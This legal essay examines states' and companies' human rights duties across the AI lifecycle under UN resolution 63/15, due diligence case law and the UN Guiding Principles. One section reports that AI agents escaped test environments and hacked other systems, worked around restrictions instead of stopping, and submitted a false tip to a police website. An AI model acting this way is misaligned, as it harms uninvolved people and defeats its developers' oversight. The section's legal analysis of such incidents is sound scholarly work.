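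The premise about what states ought to know is well supported. García Salamanca reports the High Commissioner's view that foreseeable harm is enough to trigger the duty, and that states can't plead ignorance of risks as well documented as biased algorithms. Courts have also ruled before any harm occurred. In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain would violate the ban on inhuman treatment if it extradited a murder suspect to Virginia, where he faced years on death row. But the court knew who Soering was and what danger he faced, whereas nobody can yet identify most of the people a bad design threatens.

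In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, but that the state breaches the duty only if genocide then takes place. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility contain a similar rule for duties to prevent an event. Under this rule, a state may have a duty to act on a dangerous AI design but not be in breach until someone is hurt. This makes it harder to get a court to stop the design, but it matters much less to a legislator, who can act on the duty without waiting for a breach. The rule also doesn't apply where the law requires a particular step, such as an assessment, because a state can fail to take that step even if nobody is hurt.

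General-purpose models are a bigger problem for the argument. The same model may help someone write a wedding speech in a chatbot and help decide who gets a mortgage in another company's product. If a model has no fixed use, its designers can't foresee how it will affect people, and the second premise fails. The governments that adopted the OECD's recommendation conceded part of this, writing that future AI applications and their implications "may be hard to foresee".

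One reply is that designers need to foresee only the kinds of use. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users knows that people ask it about illness, debt and divorce. In the 2024 revision, the OECD's governments asked AI actors to address uses outside the intended purpose, including deliberate misuse. Another reply is that the duty can apply at a later stage. When a bank builds a general model into its mortgage checks, the use is known, and the bank and its regulator can examine it. And some violations don't depend on the use. If a developer unlawfully copied private medical records to train a model, that is a violation however people later use the model.

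These replies save much of the argument, but the one about kinds of use could mean that no general-purpose model ever complies, because people can foresee almost any misuse of a system that answers questions on every subject. The duty has to be limited to harm that is reasonably likely or very serious. Even then, it supports an obligation to test a general model for known dangers and reduce them, but not a certificate that the model "complies with international law", because so much depends on what others do with it.

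### The review of new weapons

Military lawyers have dealt with a version of this problem in weapons reviews for almost fifty years. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances".

A review starts with what the weapon is for and how it works. The reviewers check whether a treaty bans that type of weapon outright. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, for example, before any army had used them in war. The reviewers then ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. They may approve the weapon, reject it, ask for changes or restrict where soldiers may use it. Every state that buys a weapon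 has to do its own review, even if the selling state has done one, because the two states may be bound by different treaties.

If a state reviewed a drone that identifies tanks from the air and attacks them, the reviewers would want to know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, in what terrain and in what weather. They might approve it for open desert and forbid its use near villages. If the manufacturer later retrains the software, the old test results no longer apply, and the state should review the drone again. A drone that kept learning in the field would be nearly impossible to review properly.

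Under Article 36, a state must judge a weapon by its normal expected use, according to the 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The state doesn't have to analyse every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. The same limit would suit civilian AI, but "normal use" would have to be defined more broadly, because the public uses a chatbot in many more ways than an army uses a missile.

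The reviews have serious weaknesses. The protocol doesn't specify who should carry them out, states don't have to publish the results, and relatively few states are known to have a regular procedure. It is also unclear how much military AI counts as a weapon or a "means or method of warfare". A drone that fires counts, but a program that only recommends targets to an officer may not, although it can influence who dies just as much. The Advisory Committee distinguishes AI that supports human decisions from weapons that act on their own.

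Still, Article 36 shows that international law can impose a duty on a state at the design stage, as it has since the protocol came into force in 1978. That duty comes from an express treaty provision. The two human rights covenants contain no such provision, so for civilian systems the duty has to rest on the longer argument from foreseeable use.

### Models released with open weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. After that, they can't see how people use the copies, remove a dangerous function from them or switch them off. They therefore have little control over monitoring and withdrawal, two stages of the OECD's lifecycle.

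For example, in December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the image dataset LAION-5B contained links to more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse. The German non-profit behind the dataset took it offline, but developers had already used parts of it to train openly released image generators, and nobody could take back the copies.

The Council can't have meant that a developer must stay in control of a model until it is retired, because that would make publishing open weights unlawful. Shany's commentary notes that the preamble to resolution 63/15 calls for access to open models, so that developing countries can take a full part in discussions and processes on AI. Such access is valuable because a hospital in Dhaka, for example, can run an open model on its own computers without paying a foreign company for each use or sending patients' records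 abroad.

It makes more sense to read the resolution as moving the developer's duties earlier. A developer can't control an open model after releasing it, so it should test the model before then and assume that some users will remove the safeguards. The OECD's 2026 guidance supports this reading because it treats the distribution of open-source software as a form of deployment, so publishing a model's files would count as deploying it. Companies that modify an open model and deploy it again may take on the same role for their version. If a private person misuses a copy at home, only the state where that person lives can do much about it.

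### A system sold for one purpose and used for another

Suppose a company sells schools a program that scores pupils' spoken English. A border agency buys it too, and uses the accent scores to decide which asylum seekers are lying about where they come from. Some of them are sent back to countries where they face torture.

International law forbids a state agency to return people to torture, whatever the program was designed for. The company's design was fine, because hardly anyone designing a classroom tool would have thought of asylum interviews. The OECD's 2026 guidance accepts that people can use a system in harmful ways even when its designers meant it to be harmless.

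The main problem is the sale. When a border agency orders a program for scoring accents, the company has good reason to ask how the agency will use it, and the state has good reason to require an assessment before buying. The General Assembly's 2024 list would have covered this stage under both "sale" and "procurement". The Council's list covers it only indirectly, through design and deployment. This gap matters because, as García Salamanca reports, many countries have general requirements for public authorities to conduct impact assessments but no binding standards for buying privately developed AI systems.

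The answer changes if the agency bought the program through a reseller without the company's knowledge. The company could hardly have prevented the first wrongful decision, but it would have to respond once it learned of it, for example by refusing to renew the licence. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes over the original provider's legal duties.

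### Harm during a developer's own tests

Some tests of AI systems caused harm in 2026, although developers normally run tests to prevent it. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents, which are programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters (2026). Anthropic also reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

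One of the incidents shows how a test can endanger the rights of people outside it. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. If detectives had believed a tip that named someone, an innocent person could have come under suspicion of murder. Likewise, an agent that breaks into a system containing personal records may interfere with the privacy of everyone in them.

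Resolution 63/15 covers such tests because testing is part of development. The glossary to the OECD's 2026 guidance supports the same conclusion. It quotes a definition of an AI incident that includes harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system, and calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a "hazard". The Framework Convention's exclusion for research wouldn't exempt these tests, because they clearly had the potential to interfere with people's rights.

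EU law is less clear. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models before they are "placed on the market or put into service". By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Commission seems unpersuaded. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

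The lawyers' argument is weak for models that were already on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since October 2025, so a test in July 2026 came after its release. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would make little sense if all laboratory work were exempt. But systemic risks are large-scale dangers to the EU as a whole, and one false tip in Philadelphia falls far short of that.

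A model that the company has never released is a much harder case for the Commission. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. An agent that escapes onto the internet is in the real world, but the company can argue that it was running a laboratory test that went wrong. The Act's wording supports that argument quite strongly. This is a poor result for anyone whose data the agent reached, because the Act would protect them less from an accident than from a planned trial. The exemption makes clear that other EU law, including data protection law, would still apply.

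## What states owe: the duty of due diligence

In resolution 63/15, the Council calls on states to take appropriate measures against the harm that AI does to human rights. When a private party does the harm, international courts judge the state's measures by the standard of due diligence, which requires reasonable steps to prevent the harm and to redress it. The resolution's preamble also mentions due diligence, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's commentary, but the legal duty comes from treaties and customary international law.

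### A standard of conduct

Due diligence obliges a state to make a reasonable effort to protect people, but not to succeed, just as a doctor owes a patient competent treatment rather than a cure. Suppose private landlords screen tenants with a program that rejects people from one ethnic group. This alone doesn't mean the state has breached its duty, but it has if housing discrimination was legal or if nobody was there to enforce the law against it.

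A stricter rule applies to what the state does itself. If a city's housing office uses the same program to allocate public flats, the state is discriminating, and careful testing by officials is usually no defence. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the acts of every public body count as the state's own. So do the acts of a private company when it exercises governmental authority given to it by law, for example by deciding visa applications under contract.

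Whether a state has been diligent depends on what it knew or should have known, how much influence it had and what it did. A state usually has the most influence at home, where it can pass laws, inspect companies and fine them. Whether a measure is reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and on what the measure would cost. A state wouldn't have to ban all tenant-screening software if it could prevent the harm by making landlords explain refusals and letting inspectors test the programs.

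### How courts built the standard

The High Commissioner's 2026 study of AI traces due diligence to two disputes between states, according to García Salamanca. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, fumes from a Canadian metal works had damaged farmland in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that a state may not let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but found that Albania must have known about them because it kept a close watch on that coast. The court held Albania responsible because it hadn't warned the ships.

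*Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988) brought the standard into human rights law. Manfredo Velásquez, a student, disappeared in Tegucigalpa in 1981. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that people acting under cover of public authority had taken him, which was enough to make Honduras responsible. It also held that a state can be responsible for a private crime because of "the lack of due diligence to prevent the violation" or to respond to it. The state must take reasonable steps to prevent violations, investigate them seriously, punish those responsible and compensate the victim. The court added that a violation does not by itself prove that the state failed to take preventive measures.

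The duty to respond to harm may matter more for AI than the duty to prevent it. A government may have been unable to foresee the first time a new system wrongly cut off someone's electricity, but it does not have that excuse if it ignores the complaints that follow.

The Human Rights Committee applied the same idea to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in its General Comment 31 (2004). In paragraph 8, it explained that the covenant binds only states, so it can't replace a country's own criminal or civil law. But a state can violate the covenant by "permitting or failing to take appropriate measures or to exercise due diligence" against harm caused by private parties. This duty covers only rights that can apply between private parties. An insurer could invade someone's privacy, for instance, but has no power to deny them a vote in a national election. General comments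 don't bind states, although courts often follow them.

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had failed to prevent it. In paragraph 430, the court called the duty to prevent genocide an obligation "of conduct and not one of result" and held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it. How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people concerned, which depends on its distance from the events, its political and other links to those people, and what the law allows. Serbia had a great deal of influence because it had supplied the Bosnian Serb army with money and weapons.

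The court also held that a state can't excuse itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. On that reasoning, a government that leaves a dangerous AI product alone can't defend itself by arguing that its people would have downloaded a similar one from abroad. However, the court expressly declined to set a general rule for every duty of prevention, and its ruling concerned genocide, an exceptionally grave crime. It also awarded Bosnia no compensation, because nobody had shown that Serbia could have averted the killings. People harmed by an AI system could face the same difficulty if they can prove that the state did too little but not that doing more would have spared them.

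In its unanimous advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025, the court extended this reasoning to harm with millions of sources. It held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and called the standard "stringent". A state can breach the duty by failing to regulate emissions from private companies. What a state must do depends on the available science, the level of risk and its means, and it should take a precautionary approach where the science is uncertain.

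After this opinion, a government could no longer argue that due diligence can't work for harm spread across many companies and countries. But the opinion rests on climate treaties, a long-established rule on environmental damage and an unusually strong scientific consensus, none of which covers a biased credit-scoring program. For AI, a state's duty still comes mainly from its human rights treaties.

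### The High Commissioner's study of 2026

The Council requested a study of states' obligations in its 2025 resolution on digital technologies, and the High Commissioner's office published it in June 2026. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled it for 26 June, in a half-hour slot with eight other reports. The study's official title also covers the responsibilities of businesses, but the office concentrated on states because their obligations had received comparatively little attention, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre explains.

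The office centred its study on due diligence so that it could present its demands as applications of law that already binds states. Companies already had a detailed account of what was expected of them in the UN Guiding Principles, while much of what governments had accepted on AI consisted of voluntary ethical principles. According to García Salamanca's summary, the study treats due diligence for AI as an expression of a standard decades older than the technology, and only the difficulty of applying it is new.

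That difficulty comes from four features of AI. The systems are opaque, and more so when several AI agents act on each other's output. They work at great scale. For example, a program that wrongly flags 1% of tax returns would affect 100,000 people in a country with ten million taxpayers. They depend on intrusive data collection and may treat a correlation as a cause. Their supply chains cross many borders. The High Commissioner believes these obstacles raise the threshold of what a government must do.

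The office also wants states to look for harm that no individual case would reveal. If a recruitment program rejects a qualified woman, she may never suspect discrimination. It may become visible only when someone compares thousands of results. According to CADE, the study therefore describes due diligence as a continuous process that can detect group-based and cumulative harm.

The recommendations cover most of the lifecycle. This table combines those reported by CADE and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

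| Stage | What the High Commissioner's office asks of states |
|---|---|
| Design and training | Assess the likely effect on human rights, including that of the training data, and consult the people affected |
| Purchase | Require an independent impact assessment, and write monitoring and accountability into the contract |
| Decision to deploy | Publish the assessment, list public-sector systems in a register, and refrain from deployment if serious risks remain |
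| Use | Monitor results in real conditions, require independent audits and keep meaningful human oversight |
| After harm | Let people contest a decision and have a human review it, and limit trade-secret claims that keep them out of court |

The strictest of these is the request to refrain from deployment. It applies to policing, border control, migration, welfare and military uses, and relies on the precautionary principle, under which a state should act against a serious risk before the evidence is conclusive. If an interior ministry can't find out how often a border-control program misjudges travellers, the principle may require the ministry not to use it.

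The office took much of this from the Inter-American Court's 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency, which set out an "enhanced" form of due diligence. This requires states to assess risks comprehensively with the best available science, and to provide independent monitoring, transparency and access to remedy. According to García Salamanca, the study applies this standard directly to AI. That is a bold step, because the opinion interprets treaties of the Americas, and neither the United States nor China accepts the court's jurisdiction. AI also has no body of research comparable to the climate science available to the judges. The closest equivalent is the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which had published only a preliminary report by the time the Council adopted resolution 63/15.

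García Salamanca also concludes that precaution and foreseeability shift the burden of proof, so that a state must show that deployment is safe and people do not have to prove harm. This conclusion is right for many of the state's own uses of AI, because a government that interferes with privacy must always justify doing so, but it goes too far for harm by private companies. In *Velásquez Rodríguez* the court refused to infer from a violation alone that the state had breached its duty of prevention, and no later case has reversed that rule for technology.

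The legal basis for public participation is also weak. The study treats participation and international cooperation as an obligation under Article 25 of the covenant on civil and political rights, which protects the right to take part in public affairs. Cecilia Bailliet, the UN's independent expert on international solidarity, likewise wants due diligence procedures to involve people whom AI affects directly or indirectly. But Article 25 protects only citizens. It supports consulting voters about a new police database, but does little for asylum seekers whose faces are in a border agency's system. It is also hard to see how the article obliges one state to cooperate with another.

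García Salamanca criticizes the study for not explaining how anyone could enforce these duties against a government that lacks the will or the skill to assess risks. The study ends by recommending that states use the office's advisory services. The criticism is fair, though the High Commissioner has no power to create an enforcement body and the Council is unlikely to create one soon.

### The state as regulator

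A state regulates AI companies, buys AI from them and uses it on its own population, and its duties differ in each role. As a regulator, it deals with harm caused by others, so due diligence applies in its ordinary form. The High Commissioner's office recommends a "smart mix" of binding rules and incentives, which should cover data brokers and infrastructure providers as well as developers and deployers. According to CADE, supervisors in riskier areas should have powers to investigate companies and order independent audits.

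The duty does not require every state to pass an AI law. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, notes in its report to the Council, *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), that laws on data protection, privacy and employment already apply to AI. An existing law that officials enforce would do more to satisfy the duty than an AI statute without inspectors. The group drew on more than 75 written submissions and found an urgent need for independent bodies that can audit AI systems.

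The standard also depends on a state's means. Resolution 63/15 calls for governance measures that reflect different national contexts and capacities, which is consistent with the case law. A small state with three data protection officials can't test every chatbot on sale, but it can outlaw discrimination by software, open a complaints office and ask regulators in richer states for their findings.

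### The state as buyer

A state has the most influence over what happens with an AI system when it buys it, though the purchase itself rarely violates anyone's rights. As a buyer, the state can require a bias test in the contract without the law a regulator would need to demand one. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights calls procurement "a key junction" for preventing harm by the state's own AI. Under the Guiding Principles, states should also use their purchases to promote respect for human rights among the companies they deal with.

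The group found that states mostly waste this opportunity. Only a few large businesses develop AI, so buyers have little choice and may end up locked in to one supplier. Officials often know less about a product than its sellers do and have little time to question their claims. They also tend to focus on benefits and give little attention to problems such as the exploitation of workers who label data. Most systems are trained mainly in English and are less accurate in other languages. A ministry in Kigali or Santiago could therefore buy a program that has excellent published test results but works badly on its own citizens.

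Governments are least transparent about their use of AI where transparency matters most. They tend to disclose AI in low-risk areas, while defence and intelligence agencies reveal little or nothing. Even the EU exempted law enforcement and migration authorities from publishing details of their high-risk systems in the public database when it negotiated its AI Act.

Some governments have started to use their position as buyers. Chile has standard tender language for requesting statistical measures of fairness and an analysis of bias from suppliers, the EU has drafted model contract clauses, and Rwanda plans to train its procurement departments. The group cites these as promising practices but offers no evidence that they have prevented any harm. In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells concludes from the shortage of skills that AI in the public sector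 cannot be regulated effectively without enough state capacity, because that regulation relies on procurement.

A lack of technical expertise is a much weaker legal excuse for a state when it buys AI systems than when it regulates them. A poor state can't easily stop private companies from using software it doesn't understand. But no government has to buy a system it can't evaluate, and declining takes no technical expertise.

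A Danish case shows why the buyer shouldn't supervise itself. The municipality of Helsingør had bought Chromebooks and Google's office software for all its primary schools. In 2022 the Danish data protection authority suspended their use because the municipality hadn't dealt with the risk that pupils' personal data would go to Google. Local officials had to keep the schools running, so an independent authority was in a better position to stop them. The same lesson applies to AI, although these products were not cutting-edge AI.

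### The state as user

When a state uses AI on its own population, it is responsible for the results as its own acts. An impact assessment may prevent a violation, but it doesn't excuse one. The High Commissioner's heavy use of the term "due diligence" could mislead officials on this point. A border agency that completes every recommended check and then detains a traveller arbitrarily has still violated her right to liberty.

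People can also rarely avoid the state's systems because, as the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights points out, they can't usually walk away from public services as they might from a company. In Nigeria, the government used automated criteria to select people for emergency cash payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. The criteria included owning a mobile phone and having a bank account, which may have excluded some of the poorest applicants. The government could have foreseen that problem without inspecting an algorithm. The Working Group found that most analysis of harm by public-sector AI has been done after the harm occurred.

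It also believes that states should not use some systems at all. Its chair, Lyra Jakulevičienė, called for "clear red lines" against real-time remote facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing, as quoted in ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*. Mass surveillance of a whole population is very hard to justify under existing law. The claim about live facial recognition is more debatable, because police who search for a kidnapped child's face in one railway station for two hours might meet the usual test of necessity and proportionality. There are good reasons for a complete ban, including the risk that police will gradually widen any exception, but a ban would go beyond what the treaties now require.

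### People harmed abroad

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading AI models, and people in almost every other country use them. The most contested question about due diligence is whether the state that hosts a developer owes anything to users in other countries.

A state's duties to people abroad are clearest when the state itself acts. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), two men living in the United States and Germany complained that British intelligence might have intercepted their messages. The European Court of Human Rights held that they could rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, because any interception and searching took place in Britain. The same reasoning would apply if an agency in London used AI to sort foreigners' emails.

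A state's responsibility is harder to establish when a private company makes the sale. Suppose a company in one country sells facial recognition to the police of another, who use it to find protesters and torture them. The police's own state has plainly broken international law. For the company's host state to have broken it too, the protesters must come under that state's jurisdiction. Under Article 2 of the covenant on civil and political rights, a state owes its duties to people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads this to mean that both conditions must hold, which would exclude everyone abroad. The Human Rights Committee reads it to include anyone within a state's power or effective control, wherever they are. Even on the Committee's reading, the protesters are in the power of the police, not the host state.

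Supporters of a duty answer that control over the source of the harm should be enough. The Inter-American Court accepted this for environmental damage in a 2017 advisory opinion, and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child followed it in 2021 when deciding a complaint about climate change. In General Comment 36 (2018), the Human Rights Committee similarly said that states must ensure that activities on their territory, including those of companies, respect the right to life of people abroad if the impact on them is "direct and reasonably foreseeable".

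This approach suits AI well in one respect. The victims' state can restrict how people use a model, but usually only the host state can inspect the developer's laboratory or order changes to the model before release. If the host state owes nothing to people abroad, nobody with power over the developer has a legal duty to protect them.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected an argument based on control over the source of harm in *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Six young people in Portugal had sued their own country and 32 others over greenhouse gas emissions. The court accepted that states control the emissions from their territory, but held that this did not bring people elsewhere under their jurisdiction, because a state could then owe human rights duties to almost anyone in the world. The same objection applies fully to a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people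 use. It is weaker for the sale of one surveillance system to one police force, because the host state can tell quite well who is at risk.

The 2011 commentary to the UN Guiding Principles takes a similar position to the European court. It described states as "not generally required" to regulate what their companies do abroad, but not generally prohibited from doing so either. UN expert committees have since gone further, but their views don't bind states.

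Another objection is that requiring the United States to protect every foreign user of an American model would interfere with self-government abroad. It would in effect set rules for speech, lending and schooling in countries whose people can't vote for its government. Many developing countries would resent that at least as much as they resent being ignored. A duty limited to killing, torture and similarly grave harm would mostly avoid this problem, since no state can claim a sovereign right to torture.

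A wider duty would be harder for states to accept. *Digital rights and the outer limits of international human rights law* identifies duties to people abroad and duties to regulate business as two of the developments now changing human rights law, and warns that these changes might raise concerns about the law's political acceptability. The United States no longer takes part in the Council and is unlikely to return to support a duty that would fall mainly on itself and China.

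The older rule from Trail Smelter avoids the jurisdiction problem because states owe the duty to each other, so it doesn't depend on an individual being under a state's jurisdiction. But it is uncertain how far the rule extends beyond physical damage. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but listed this as a voluntary norm. Also, in the example of the protesters, the only state that could complain is the one whose police are torturing them.

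A host state's general duty to everyone abroad is therefore not established law. The case for a narrow duty is much stronger where the state knows that a particular system will probably contribute to grave abuse and could stop the sale. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights objects that EU law allows companies to export AI systems that are banned within the EU. A government that has banned a system at home can hardly claim that it didn't know the danger, and it can control exports. Whether it had breached the duty would then depend only on the question of jurisdiction.

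Germany's Federal Constitutional Court showed in July 2025 how a court might draw such a line. Yemenis who had lost relatives in an American drone strike wanted Germany to act because the United States relays drone signals through its air base at Ramstein. The court held that Germany can owe protection to people abroad if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The Yemenis lost because they hadn't shown such a danger. The judgment interprets the German constitution and doesn't bind other countries, but its two conditions would work reasonably well for AI exports.

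Volker Türk addressed his September 2026 call for "red lines" to the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He would need their agreement less if the law already clearly required them to protect people abroad.

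## What companies are expected to do under the UN Guiding Principles

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, every company should respect human rights wherever it operates, even if no government requires it to. This matters for an AI developer with users in a hundred countries, because its home state may have no obligations to them. But the Principles are soft law, so they don't bind any company.

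### Where the Principles came from

In 2003 a UN expert body approved draft "Norms" that would have given companies many of the same human rights duties as states. Business groups fought the draft, and in 2004 the Commission on Human Rights, the Council's predecessor, said the draft had no legal standing. In 2005 the UN Secretary-General appointed John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, to find an approach that both governments and companies would accept.

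In his 2011 report to the United Nations, Ruggie wrote that he had found many codes and initiatives, but none large enough "to truly move markets". In 2008 he made a single recommendation, that the Council support a framework called "Protect, Respect and Remedy", and the Council welcomed it unanimously. He then turned the framework into 31 principles, which the Council endorsed on 16 June 2011. This was the first time that the Council or its predecessor had endorsed a text of this kind that governments hadn't negotiated themselves, according to *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles* (2017), by Ruggie and his former legal adviser, John Sherman.

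The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) follow the framework's three parts. Principles 1 to 10 cover the state's duty to protect people from harm by companies, Principles 11 to 24 cover the company's responsibility to respect human rights, and Principles 25 to 31 cover remedy.

### Why companies have a "responsibility"

Ruggie chose the word "duty" for states and "responsibility" for companies. Since human rights treaties don't bind companies, he based their responsibility on what society expects of them. The commentary to Principle 11 calls it "a global standard of expected conduct" that applies regardless of what states are able or willing to do. Legal liability is a separate matter, governed mostly by national law.

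A company's responsibility to respect human rights carries less weight in court than a state's duty, but it applies in more situations. If a company sells cameras marketed as able to read pupils' emotions to schools in a country with no privacy law, it breaks no local law, and its home state may have no duty towards the pupils. The company still has a responsibility to respect the pupils' privacy, but they can't sue it for failing to do so. States have been negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights since 2015 and still haven't agreed on a text.

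A company is expected to respect at least all the rights in the Universal Declaration, the two covenants and the International Labour Organization's principles on fundamental rights at work. Doing good elsewhere doesn't offset harm, so a developer that trained software on stolen patient records has failed to meet this responsibility even if it gives the software to hospitals for free. The responsibility also applies to small companies. A start-up with twelve employees can build a searchable database of millions of faces, and under the United Nations commentary, its precautions should match the harm it could do.

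### What resolution 63/15 says about companies

Yuval Shany writes in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics in AI that the preamble to resolution 63/15 mentions the Guiding Principles, due diligence and impact assessment. The Council lists the Principles with the two covenants among the general standards relevant to AI. In Shany's summary, the operative paragraph closest to this subject is the one on international law.

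The General Assembly was more direct in its 2024 resolution on AI. In operative paragraph 9, quoted in full by Baker McKenzie, it encouraged the private sector to act in line with the Guiding Principles. The difference has little legal effect, but the Assembly's wording will be more useful to a campaigner writing to an AI company because it is a request to companies.

Governments can also make the request themselves, as Principle 2 recommends. In its 2025 statement to the Council, *UN Human Rights Council 59*, the UK Government said it expects all businesses to carry out human rights due diligence on the design, development and use of AI.

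### Human rights due diligence, step by step

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and reports its harm to human rights. Principle 17 divides it into four steps, which Principles 18 to 21 describe in more detail. Before starting, the company should publish a human rights policy that its most senior managers have approved.

A company about to launch a companion chatbot for teenagers would first assess whom the product could harm and how, usually through a human rights impact assessment. Under Principle 18, it should draw on expert advice and consult the people at risk. It would need to talk to teenagers or, if it couldn't, to people who know them well, such as child psychiatrists and helpline staff. It would look at the users' health and privacy, and the privacy of the friends and relatives they talk about. A high score on a general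 safety test wouldn't be enough, because the aim is "to understand the specific impacts on specific people".

The company must then act on what it found. If the chatbot sometimes agrees with users who say they are worthless, someone needs the authority to delay the launch and the money to fix the fault. Principle 19 therefore covers budgets, internal decisions and who is in charge. An ethics team that can only advise the product team is not enough to meet it.

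After the launch, the company tracks whether its measures work. It could sample conversations and count the dangerous replies, but the count might fall only because teenagers in trouble have stopped using the chatbot. Under Principle 20, the company should also use feedback from outside, including from the people affected.

Finally, the company communicates what it has done. Under Principle 21, a company whose work carries a risk of severe harm should report formally, with enough information for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate. It may withhold details that would endanger someone or reveal legitimate business secrets. The Principles don't require it to publish the impact assessment itself.

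The commentary calls on companies to repeat the assessment before a product launch or a major change, when conditions outside the company change, and periodically in between. A developer that replaces the model behind its chatbot every few months would be doing assessments almost continuously. A company with thousands of suppliers and customers may start with those where the risk is greatest.

### Judging severity

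Under the Principles, the severity of harm depends on its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character". Scale means how grave the harm is, and scope means how many people suffer it. Harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to the position they were in before.

An AI tutor that teaches a million pupils the wrong date for a battle causes harm that is wide in scope but trivial in scale and can be corrected. A mistranslation that sends one asylum seeker back to a torturer harms only one person, but the harm is grave and irreversible. The United Nations' 2012 guide to interpreting the Principles confirms that harm can be severe on just one of the three criteria. Under Principle 24, a company that can't address everything at once should start with the most severe harm and any harm that would become irremediable if it waited.

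Under the Guiding Principles, companies consider harm to other people, and a grave harm can take priority even if it is unlikely. In ordinary risk management, by contrast, a company weighs the likelihood of a loss against its cost to the business.

The weakness of the method is that it has no common unit for comparing harms. The Principles contain no formula for deciding whether it is worse for a bank's program to close ten thousand accounts by mistake or for a police program to cause one innocent man to be jailed for a week. Consulting the people affected helps, but the company still makes the decision, and it has an obvious temptation to rank the problems that are cheapest to fix highest.

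### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

A company's responsibilities also depend on how it is involved in the harm. Principle 13 distinguishes between causing harm through its own activities, contributing to harm together with others, and being directly linked to harm through a business relationship without having contributed to it. This table applies the distinction to three kinds of AI company.

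| Company | Causes harm | Contributes to harm | Is directly linked to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its chatbot reveals one user's medical history to another | It sells police a face-matching model and hides the high error rate for dark-skinned women, and police arrest the wrong woman | A customer gets round reasonable safeguards and uses the model to write threats to journalists |
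| Cloud host | Its data centre drains the well that a village drinks from | It builds a system to order for an agency that it knows is spying on a whole population | A customer rents ordinary storage and secretly keeps unlawful recordings there |
| Deployer | A bank's program refuses loans to people from one ethnic group | A retailer's software sets delivery targets so tight that its contractors' drivers can't take breaks | An insurer uses a chatbot whose developer bought data from a firm that cheats its workers of pay |

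A company that causes harm should stop, and one that contributes to harm should end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce any harm that remains. Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. A company that is only directly linked to the harm should also use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. Before leaving, it should consider whether doing so would make things worse for the people affected.

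The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights notes that a business is responsible for respecting human rights across the life cycle of AI systems, including those that it uses but other companies developed. As a deployer, the bank in the table therefore has this responsibility even though a supplier developed its software.

A cloud host has great leverage over its customers but sees little of what they do with its services. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that its own review had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. After a second review, Microsoft said in September that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and it cut off some of the unit's storage and AI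 services. Few suppliers of machinery or weapons could withdraw their products so quickly. But Microsoft also said that it doesn't read its customers' content, for privacy reasons. This is a dilemma, because a host that inspected all its customers' files to catch a few abusers would itself interfere with privacy on a huge scale.

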